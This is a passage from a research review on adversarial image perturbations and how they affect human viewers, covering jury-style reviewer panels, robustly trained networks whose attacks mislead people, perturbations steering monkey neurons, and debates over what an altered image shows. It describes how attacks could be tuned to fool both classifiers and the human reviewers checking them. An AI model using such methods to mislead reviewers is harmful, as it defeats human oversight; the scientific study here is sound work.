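An organisation that doesn't trust a single reviewer can ask several and follow the majority. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Dietrich and List (2004) restate and then criticise in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. That probability approaches zero if the errors are still independent but each juror is right slightly less than half the time.

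Suppose that each of n viewers, where n is odd, independently picks the copy favoured by the networks with probability p. The probability that a majority picks it is

P(majority) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of viewers who pick that copy, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k viewers out of n. The table shows the result for 52%, which people scored at ε = 2 in Experiment 4, and for 56%, the middle of the range for all sizes.

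| Viewers | Majority picks the predicted copy if p = 52% | Majority picks the predicted copy if p = 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 11 | 55% | 66% |
| 101 | 66% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 90% | over 99.9% |

If each of 101 viewers has a 52% chance of voting in the direction of the bias, the expected count is only about two votes above half. The actual count typically varies by about five, so the majority often goes the other way. With 1,001 viewers, the expected count is about 20 votes above half and the typical variation is about 16. Adding viewers averages out their random differences but doesn't remove a bias they all share, so the majority of a larger panel is more likely to follow that bias.

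Dietrich and List make this point about evidence in court. Jurors who all hear the same testimony are not independent in the way the theorem requires, because misleading testimony pushes them all in the same direction. Adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings of the evidence, but not for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that it is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Reviewers who all look at the same perturbed image are in a similar position.

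The 52% measures how often people pick one omelette over another as the more cat-like. A panel of 1,001 people would probably agree with the networks on that choice, but nearly all of its members would still say that both pictures show an omelette.

Whether a panel would misclassify an image depends on how often people name the object wrongly, which was 13.5% of the time in the untimed cat and dog task. If every reviewer independently had that chance of error on every image, adding reviewers would help because each one would usually be right. The majority of a three-person panel would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of an eleven-person panel about 0.15% of the time.

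But an average error rate of 13.5% could mean that every image misleads about one viewer in seven, or that a few images mislead almost everyone and the rest mislead nobody. When most people get an image wrong, adding reviewers makes the wrong verdict more likely, and an attacker could look for such images by testing them on people beforehand. Some images in the 2023 experiments swayed separate groups of participants, but only in the comparison task.

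People also tend to agree with one another about unclear images, whether or not they agree with a network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports untimed judgements from 60 people. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time, on images where robust classifiers did no better than chance.

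A 2-point bias could decide a reviewer's verdict only if the other evidence were almost evenly balanced, as when a picture is so unclear that reviewers already split evenly between two labels. The paired experiments create that balance artificially, and Veerabadran and colleagues did not test any practical consequences. They are concerned that a weak effect on each viewer can be reliable across a large population. They expect an attacker could make a photograph of a politician look slightly more cat-like, but leave open whether the same method could make the politician look more trustworthy.

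## Why do attacks on robustly trained models affect people more?

Perturbations computed on a robust model often completely change what people say a picture shows, while perturbations of the same size computed on a standard model barely affect it. This is probably because robust training stops a network from relying on faint patterns that people hardly respond to. An attacker then has to alter larger features, such as outlines and markings, to change the network's answer, and people rely on many of these features too.

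### Equal perturbations from two kinds of model

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, directly compared standard neural networks with robustly trained ("robustified") ones. They perturbed photographs of nine kinds of animal using four versions of the image classifier ResNet-50. One was a standard model, and the other three had been trained to withstand perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively.

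The 119 participants worked online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, then clicked one of nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. They had no time limit for answering. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, and the researchers used people's mistakes on these to correct for random clicking.

With untargeted attacks of length 30 on the model trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same length from the standard model had almost no effect, so the difference must come from the content of the perturbations rather than their size.

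In the targeted attacks, the researchers pushed each photograph toward each of the other eight animals. With perturbations of length 30, people chose the target about 60% of the time. If the perturbations had merely made the animal unrecognisable, people would have guessed and picked the target about one time in nine (11%). The pictures must have contained something that looked like the target.

Targeted perturbations from the standard model did not make people choose the target. Neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with the change scaled down to the same size. A dog with a faint crab laid over it still looks like a dog. A perturbation from a robust model can concentrate the same amount of change where it matters most.

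The choice of starting picture made little difference. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same nine animals from another source and 55% for miscellaneous photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from random noise raised it to 70%, perhaps because there was no original object to compete with the target. For some targets, though, the images made from noise were not convincing pictures.

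These findings are compatible with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found with standard models, because someone who leans slightly toward "cat" while looking at a dog will still click "dog". Veerabadran and colleagues also attacked six networks at once, whereas Gaziv and colleagues attacked one at a time.

### How large is a length of 30?

Gaziv and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a length of 30 on their scale is 7,650 on the 0–255 scale. To find the typical change to each value, divide the length by the square root of the number of values:

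30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, and 0.077 × 255 ≈ 20 levels

| L2 length (values from 0 to 1) | Change to each value if spread evenly | What the length corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 levels | Training limit of the model whose attacks affected people most |
| 9 | 6 levels | Point at which that model's targets drew more than 10% of answers |
| 30 | 20 levels | Attacks that changed about 90% of answers |
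| 130 | 85 levels | Typical distance between two unrelated photographs |
| 388 | 255 levels | Distance from a black image to a white one |

A change of 20 levels is easy to see, since people in the survey by Redgrave and Czajka usually spotted perturbations less than half that size. If the attacker concentrates the whole perturbation on a quarter of the values, each can change by about 39 levels.

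The researchers call these perturbations small for two other reasons. Random noise of the same length does not stop people from recognising a picture, and the altered picture is much closer to the original than to any unrelated photograph. Both are true, but neither means that a reviewer would overlook the change. Participants had no button to report that a picture had been altered, so the experiment did not measure how many would have reported it.

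The disruption was about the same at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, even though 800 milliseconds is long enough for people to move their eyes around the picture. If feedback in the brain normally corrects a misleading first impression, it did not correct this one. A reviewer can sometimes study a picture for a minute or compare it with the original, but participants in the experiment could not. (*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* is the conference version of the same paper.)

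People were still harder to mislead than networks. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the images on a second network that, like the participants, had played no part in making them. It had the same design and training as the network used to make the images, but different random starting weights. People needed perturbations about twice as large as this second network did to make errors at the same rate.

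### Why robust training makes perturbations meaningful

Imagine that photographs of cats and dogs differ in two ways. One is a faint pattern in which every value differs by a single level. The other is the shape of the ears, which affects 5% of the values by 60 levels each. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 length needed to turn one class into the other is:

faint pattern: √150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.5

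ears: √7,526 × 60/255 ≈ 20

A standard model can use both cues, because both help it classify ordinary photographs. But during robust training with a limit of 3, the attack can reverse the faint pattern in every picture. A network that relied on the pattern would then give wrong answers, so training makes the network rely on it less. The attack cannot redraw the ears within that limit, so they remain a useful cue.

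Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat by a length of up to 30 to make it look like a dog. Against the standard model, the most efficient method is to add the faint pattern and others like it, and a person still sees a cat under some haze. Those patterns don't affect the robust model, so the attacker has to redraw the ears. A person who recognises dogs partly by their ears may then see a dog.

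A robust model's gradient tends to follow features that a person can recognise, while a standard model's usually looks like noise. Researchers describe robust models as having "perceptually aligned gradients". In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) call this a key property for making perturbations that people can interpret.

The way perturbations transfer between networks fits this account. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations made for a robust model also worked well on a second copy trained from a different initialisation, while those made for the standard model lost more of their effect on its second copy. Some of the faint patterns a standard model uses therefore seem to be specific to that one network, so there is little reason to expect people to respond to them.

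Bartoldson and colleagues suggest a further reason, citing evidence that people and networks rely on overlapping ranges of spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes in a picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A perturbation outside the human range could mislead a network without affecting a person.

The ears example explains why fragile cues disappear, but not why the surviving cues should be ones that people use. A network could rely on a large, sturdy feature that means nothing to people. In the experiment, stronger robust training did not steadily bring networks closer to human vision. Perturbations from the model trained at a limit of 3 affected people more than those from the model trained at 1, but raising the limit to 10 made perturbations of a given length less effective. Reznik and colleagues found that robust models still disagree with people about many pictures.

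### Errors that a robust model and a reviewer share

Robust training reduces the number of attacks that succeed, but those that still succeed are more likely to mislead the human reviewer as well. The 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives rough numbers.

Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures when they attacked it at ε = 8. Three members of the research team classified those attacked pictures, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then classified the clean versions. Each did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones, and the average drop was 25%.

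The researchers did not show people the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network had classified correctly. They assumed people would get all of these right, which gives an average human score of 90.46% for the full set. That is an upper estimate, since people would surely have missed a few. The score implies that the average person was right on about 64% of the pictures that had misled the network.

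The network and the average reviewer would therefore both be wrong on about 950 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. The attack did not cause all of these shared errors, because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise even when clean. Judging by the drop of 25%, people would have misclassified roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 pictures without the perturbation. The true figure may be higher, because the judges saw the attacked versions before the clean ones.

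Bartoldson and colleagues also sorted the 2,629 pictures by whether they still showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. They used GPT-4, a model that accepts both text and images, as a fourth judge. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of those (about 280), the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Those people may have made a mistake, or they may have correctly described a picture that had changed.

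GPT-4 classified 44% of the 2,629 pictures correctly, about 20 points below the human average. Although the attack had not targeted GPT-4, it would have caught fewer of the network's errors as a second checker than a person did.

The human score is close to the ceiling that the researchers predicted for networks. They trained many robust models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, then fitted a curve to the results. For training images of perfect quality, it takes this form:

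loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. The fitted value of E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Reaching the human score with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

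The two figures of about 90% might have a common cause. If an attack can change roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that they no longer fit their labels, neither a network nor a person can score much above 90% against the original labels. When the researchers removed these invalid pictures, the estimated human score rose to 96.46% and the network's rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The agreement may also be partly luck, because one figure comes from three judges who all worked on the project and the other is extrapolated far beyond any network the researchers trained.

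Attacks at ε = 8 can mislead a standard model on every picture, but the human experiments suggest that few of those perturbations would change a reviewer's answer. An attentive reviewer would then have far more errors to catch than with a robust model, but each would be easier to recognise. An organisation that replaces a standard model with a robust one shouldn't assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

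### Perturbed images in the brain

If attacks on standard models barely change human judgement, they should not change the brain's response much either. Two small studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, broadly support this.

In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people, including a member of the research team. The participants viewed 40 photographs, versions perturbed to mislead the early network AlexNet, and noise-like images that AlexNet confidently assigned to the original classes. The researchers measured how much the patterns of brain activity differed between every pair of images of the same type. They then checked whether pairs that differed a lot in one type also differed a lot in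 another.

The brain patterns for perturbed photographs were organised much like those for the originals in almost every visual area tested, but the patterns for the noise images mostly were not. Brain activity therefore followed what people saw, even though AlexNet put the noise images in the same classes as the originals.

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people and found a small difference in how they responded to clean and perturbed photographs. The researchers had perturbed the photographs so that a standard model would label them all "gibbon". Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pressed a button if it was in the same category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time on clean pictures, and 97.7% and 96.6% on pictures from two kinds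 of attack.

That task could easily miss a subtle effect. A person who mistook a human face for a gibbon's would still call it animate. In the scans, the brain patterns for attacked pictures weakly resembled the network's patterns for clean pictures, but the brain patterns for clean pictures did not. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual areas register the perturbation without any effect on what people perceive. The result is hard to interpret, though, because clean pictures should have matched best if the scans had picked up processing that people and the network share. Each type of picture also had its own scanning runs, so ordinary differences between runs may have contributed.

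Each measurement in an fMRI scan pools the activity of many neurons. Electrodes can record from far fewer at a time, and recordings from monkeys show much greater sensitivity. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Each site picks up one neuron or a few neighbouring ones.

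The researchers could not compute a gradient through a monkey's brain either, so they fitted a robust network to predict the response at each site and used it as a substitute. They attacked the network, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, and used the new recordings to improve the network, repeating the process over six days. At an L2 length of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

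To compare neurons with the units of a network, Guo and colleagues defined sensitivity as

sensitivity = average over images of [ largest change in response within the limit ] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's response across ordinary pictures. By this measure, the neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust networks. Their true sensitivity must be at least as high as the measured value, because the fitted network was only an approximation of the brain. The common belief that the neurons behind primate vision are more robust than any artificial network was therefore already doubtful in 2022.

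A large change in one neuron's response does not necessarily mean that the monkey will misidentify the picture. Image changes of length 10, about 7 levels per value, could raise a site's average response to pictures from its least preferred category to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean pictures from its most preferred category. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like anything from the preferred category. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so an attacker can push one of them far outside its normal range without making a dog look like something else.

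Later work made this kind of control more precise. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to raise activity at chosen sites in three monkeys while leaving neighbouring sites alone. On the first day they recorded responses to about 10,000 photographs, typically at ten sites, and fitted a robust network to those responses. Overnight they used the network to compute perturbations for new photographs, and the next day they showed the monkey the perturbed versions.

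In one example, a site that produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed ones, while the other recorded sites changed little. When the researchers targeted particular combinations of sites, the intended change was about 2.6 times the unintended one. The method also worked when they showed sequences of crops from a larger scene, each for about 180 milliseconds, to imitate eye movements.

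Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this only by looking at the pictures themselves. They did not test whether the monkeys, or any people, saw something different. They recorded from about ten sites in a region with about 10 million neurons, so it is unknown whether the method could steer enough of the region to change what an animal perceives.

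These experiments used robust networks, and a direct comparison shows that this choice matters. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to neurons in face-responsive areas of two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Both networks predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make a series of 11 versions of each of ten photographs, meant to raise or lower a neuron's activity in even steps.

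| Correlation between intended and actual response | Robust model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The averages cover only five recording sites in each monkey, but the gap is large in both. As with human answers, the networks differ little on ordinary photographs and a great deal on perturbed ones. To drive the same neurons, the robust model emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard model relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

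A fuller evaluation by the same group in 2026 again found stronger control with robust models, according to Reznik and colleagues. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report more broadly that a model can predict neurons well and still fail to control them. A good match between a network and the brain on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that the two share adversarial weaknesses.

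### Using perturbations to help people

Talbot and colleagues changed pictures to raise a robust model's score for the correct class, which an attacker would try to lower. In their first experiment, 62 people saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. They correctly named 75% of the animals in the unaltered pictures and up to 84% in the enhanced ones, when the change had an L2 length of 20. Three ordinary methods of improving lighting and contrast made no significant difference, although they changed the pictures more.

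The same score also predicted which photographs people would find difficult. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, there is about a 72% chance that the correct answer belongs to the picture with the higher score, where 50% would mean no relationship. Pictures that are hard for a robust model therefore tend to be hard for people too, even without an attack.

Talbot and colleagues then used both findings to teach beginners to sort pictures of four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. One group started with easy, strongly enhanced pictures, which became harder and less enhanced as training went on. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. Both groups then took a test on unaltered pictures they had not seen before.

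| Task | Accuracy by chance | Control group | Taught with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% |

The model-taught group also scored higher on colon tissue. Across the three tasks, its margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than the control group's, and its training took 20% to 23% less time. Most groups had only about 30 people. Enhancing pictures without also selecting easy ones raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions. People therefore seem to have learned something from the altered pictures that applied to real ones too.

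Those lessons depend on what the model has learned. Strong enhancement made pictures of harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The skin-lesion pictures came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement could pass that bias on to the learner. A reviewer trained this way might become more accurate overall but more likely to miss the melanomas that the model misses.

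## Has the person been fooled, or has the image changed?

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of bananas until people say it shows a crocodile. Those people may have made a mistake, or the picture may now show a crocodile. This question arises for strong attacks on robust models, but hardly for very small perturbations, which have not made people misname objects in any experiment. Studying the picture for longer can't always settle it.

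### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has found a proper adversarial example for people. They start from the definition used for networks. Let f(i) be a classifier's answer for an image i, and suppose that it matches the true label l. Adding a perturbation δ produces an adversarial example if

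f(i + δ) ≠ l, and the size of δ is at most ε

In a targeted attack, f(i + δ) must equal the target. To apply the definition to people, replace f with a person's answer.

Wichmann and Geirhos perturbed a photograph of bananas so that ResNet-50 classified it as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the perturbation. They changed no pixel value by more than 1% of the scale (ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255). A size limit is essential because without one an attacker could replace the bananas with a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation this small would make a person see a crocodile, though they concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows.

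Wichmann and Geirhos's best argument is that attacks on networks are general. People misclassify plenty of pictures, including difficult photographs, drawings that look like either a duck or a rabbit, and visual illusions, but each of these misleads them because of something peculiar to that picture. An attack on a standard network can make it classify almost any photograph as any chosen object, and the duck-rabbit trick can't do that to people. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore call the images that mislead people hard, ambiguous or illusory, and object to calling them adversarial. They explain the difference by arguing that people recognise objects largely by shape, and that a tiny perturbation can't move an outline far.

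Wichmann and Geirhos think many readers have misunderstood the 2018 experiment with brief displays. Even on clean pictures, its participants were right only about 75% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. The two possible answers were always similar, and much of each picture fell outside the centre of gaze. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the perturbations were more than noise to human vision, but they regard the experiment as a study of edge cases.

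They also describe the result that would prove them wrong. People would see the perturbed bananas at the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with ε = 0.01, and would answer "crocodile" when the only other choice was "banana". None of the experiments described so far meets all these conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues included perturbations within the limit and gave people unlimited time, but asked them to compare two copies of a picture. Gaziv and colleagues did ask people to name the object, but made much larger changes. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation within the limit has an L2 length of at most

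0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

Their attacks needed more than twice that length to draw even a tenth of people's answers to the target.

The conjecture therefore stands, but those larger attacks weaken the argument from generality. They worked on many kinds of photograph and toward any of several targets, so the resulting images aren't isolated cases like the duck-rabbit. People and networks may differ mainly in how large a change each can withstand.

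### What counts as a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute in 2018, when they defined an adversarial example by the mistake it causes rather than by a departure from human judgement. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and people in a hurry are probably bad at finding it.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the other kind of definition, which excludes people. It compares a classifier h with a "ground truth" g, which represents how a human would classify the image. If x′ is a slightly perturbed version of x, it is an adversarial example when

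g(x′) = g(x), h(x) = g(x) and h(x′) ≠ g(x′)

If the classifier is the human whose answers define g, then h = g, and the last condition becomes g(x′) ≠ g(x′), which no image can satisfy.

Wichmann and Geirhos avoid this contradiction by comparing the person's answer with the label of the original photograph. This assumes that the label is still correct after the perturbation, and only the small size of the change ensures that it is. Few people would claim that changing a photograph of bananas by 1% turns it into a picture of a crocodile. Elsayed and colleagues made the same assumption at ε = 32, a limit about 12 times as large, where it is less safe.

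Much of the disagreement is about which results should be called "adversarial." Wichmann and Geirhos reserve the word for a tiny change that could get any image classified as anything, while Elsayed and colleagues accept a visible change that makes people make mistakes somewhat more often. Someone could accept all the experimental results and still use either definition.

### Who can correct an unhurried viewer?

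Elsayed and colleagues could check their assumption because their participants saw each picture only briefly. People with unlimited time to look at the same picture can better judge what it shows, and they generally still saw the original animal. The researchers therefore concluded that they had fooled the hurried viewers and had not changed what the picture showed.

The same check doesn't work on viewers who have no time limit. Asking more of them shows whether they agree, but they could all be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues recognised that anyone trying to fool such viewers would need a better source of ground truth than human labels.

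A ruler can settle some illusions, such as two equal lines that appear to differ in length, but no instrument can measure whether a set of pixels shows a cat or a dog. Investigators can establish what was in front of the camera by examining the original object or tracing how the file was made, but this may not establish what the altered picture shows. If someone paints a convincing crocodile over a photo of bananas, a viewer who answers "crocodile" has described the picture correctly and is wrong only about what the photographer saw.

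Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, because it is artificial and its only purpose is to make people and networks disagree. This is plausible for images that began as random noise, but too strong for perturbed photographs, which began as pictures of real objects.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe the "invalid" images they found, which no longer seemed to show the labelled class, in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They argue that the attack is flawed because it creates pictures that no longer fit their labels, and that benchmarks should leave these pictures out. Yet they also present examples of them as "showing brittleness in human visual perception". If a picture labelled "horse" no longer shows a horse, people who see something else in it are not displaying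 brittleness.

People were wrong about which object the original photograph showed, but they may have been right about what the altered picture shows. The researchers call an invalid picture "ambiguous" if it shows no object clearly, and "deceptive" if most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. In an ambiguous picture, the attack may simply have destroyed the evidence of the original object, so only the deceptive pictures are good candidates for having become pictures of something else.

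The validity test can't settle whether a picture changed or the judges were fooled, because it relies on the judges' own answers. A picture that still showed a horse but misled nearly everyone would fail the test. Removing pictures that most viewers got wrong was also bound to raise the human score, so the higher score is not independent evidence that the removed pictures had changed.

In a further experiment, researchers could tell new viewers what a picture originally showed, such as a horse, and ask them to trace its outline. A control group would get a false hint. If the true hint helped people find the horse, it was still in the picture and the first viewers had missed it. If the true hint worked no better than the false one, the horse was probably gone.

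Reznik and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring agreement instead of correctness, using generated pictures rather than photographs of real objects. They also warn that perturbations can transfer from robust networks to people even if networks and people categorize images differently. A change in a robust network's answer is therefore poor evidence that an attack has changed what a picture shows.

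### Errors, or patterns that people can't see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns standard models rely on, which they call non-robust features, help to predict the correct class. This challenges the assumption that a network is responding to nothing real when it gives an answer we call a mistake. To a network, "ears" and "a tail" are no more natural than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

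To test this, they perturbed each training picture until a standard model assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection seemed mislabelled. The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
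|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Pictures perturbed toward a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Pictures perturbed toward a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every picture from one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have misclassified the test pictures. The networks scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They could do so only because the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

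Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decide which changes to a picture should not matter, and nothing built into a network makes it ignore the same changes.

Buckner connects this result to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every green emerald found so far supports the claim that all emeralds are green, but it equally supports the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. We can't decide from past observations alone which pattern to rely on. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that generally works. Networks didn't inherit that sense, and Buckner asks whether some of the patterns they find could be useful to science even though people can't perceive them.

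However, a pattern can predict well without being a feature of the object. Buckner's example is lens flare, which reliably shows where the light is in a photographed scene but comes from the camera. Buckner calls such patterns artifacts, and contrasts them with real features that only some observers can detect, such as plumage colours that look vivid to other birds but dull to people. One way to tell artifacts from real features is to look for the same pattern with several unrelated methods, since an artifact of one method is less likely to appear in the others.

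Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something close to this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made pictures containing only the fragile patterns that a standard model uses, and others containing only the sturdier patterns that a robust model uses. They then trained networks on these pictures with one method that learns from labels and three that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the least successful method, networks trained on the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10 reached 31% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary pictures, compared with 79% for the sturdier patterns. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they had extracted those patterns from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that method.

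Some attacks don't use such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between models and don't teach a new network anything about real pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common these "bugs" are by attacking one network and checking whether four others, identical except for their random starting weights, also changed their answers. Small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns that the networks shared.

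Bugs are also easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures from attacks designed not to transfer, the network returned to the original label about 86% of the time. After the same changes, pictures from ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

This makes it unlikely that bugs caused the biases people showed in the experiments that used standard models. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks at once, and the 2023 attacks also had to work after the image was rotated, shrunk or shifted. Both steps should filter out bugs, so people were probably responding to patterns that many networks share. Nobody has yet checked this by sorting the human results in this way.

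Even if those patterns are real, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an attacker adds them. The network may correctly detect the patterns and still misidentify the animal as a cat, just as an investigator may correctly match a planted fingerprint and still be wrong about who was in the room.

### Saying what was there before

A reviewer often has only the altered image and must say what the original showed. If the crocodile conjecture is true, perturbations within ε = 0.01 won't make the reviewer see a crocodile in a picture of bananas, so the reviewer can overrule the network. The conjecture doesn't cover larger changes.

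If a larger perturbation has misled the reviewer but the original object is still recognisable, more time, a larger display or a colleague's suggestion might help the reviewer see it. If the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, looking carefully won't help, because the reviewer will describe the altered picture accurately and still be wrong about the original. Only outside evidence can then correct the answer, such as the unaltered file, a photograph from another camera or the object itself.

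The reviewer can't reliably tell from the image alone whether they have been fooled or the image has changed. Noticing the perturbation is a reason to ask for outside evidence of what the picture showed before, because the altered image doesn't reveal that.

The work on non-robust features also complicates the reviewer's job, because a network that gives an absurd-looking answer may have detected a real pattern that the reviewer can't see, or an attacker may have planted that pattern. Overruling the network would discard useful evidence in the first case but prevent an error in the second. To tell which case it is, the reviewer needs to know where the image came from and whether anyone could have altered it.

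## Do people and networks use the same visual features?

People and networks use some of the same visual features, but they don't divide images into categories in the same way. People can often see something in a strange image that fits the label a network gave it, especially if they have only a few labels to choose from. But researchers can make images that nearly everyone puts in one category and a network, even a robust one, confidently puts in another.

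### Guessing the label of a meaningless pattern

An attacker can start from random patterns instead of a photograph. A program generates the patterns, keeps the ones that a network rates as most like a baseball, alters them slightly and repeats the process. It may end up with a set of red cross-hatched lines that the network labels "baseball" with more than 99% confidence. Researchers call such patterns fooling images, and their creators described some of them as completely unrecognisable to people.

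Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. In the first experiment, 185 people saw 48 patterns made to fool AlexNet, a network from 2012. Each pattern appeared with the network's label and a label taken from another pattern. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more often than chance.

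Further experiments offered more labels or used other kinds of image.

| Images | Options | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random second label | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, with every label shown | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
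| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who beat chance, which was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people chose the network's label. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they chose the network's label about 10% of the time.

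The two measures differ so much because beating chance is easy when chance is 2%. Someone who guesses on 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. The probability of k matches by guessing is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

This gives a 37% chance of exactly one match and a 26% chance of two or more. If everyone guessed at random, about 45% of people would count as agreeing with the network (26% plus half of 37%). If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

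The share of people who choose the network's label more often than chance is a good test of whether the label has any connection with what people see, but a poor measure of how strong that connection is, because someone with a slight preference for the label counts as much as someone who always chooses it.

Agreement also varied widely between images, which the average doesn't show. One pattern looked like a chain-link fence, and nearly everyone could see it. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that the network's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns. It was the most popular choice for only about a quarter of them.

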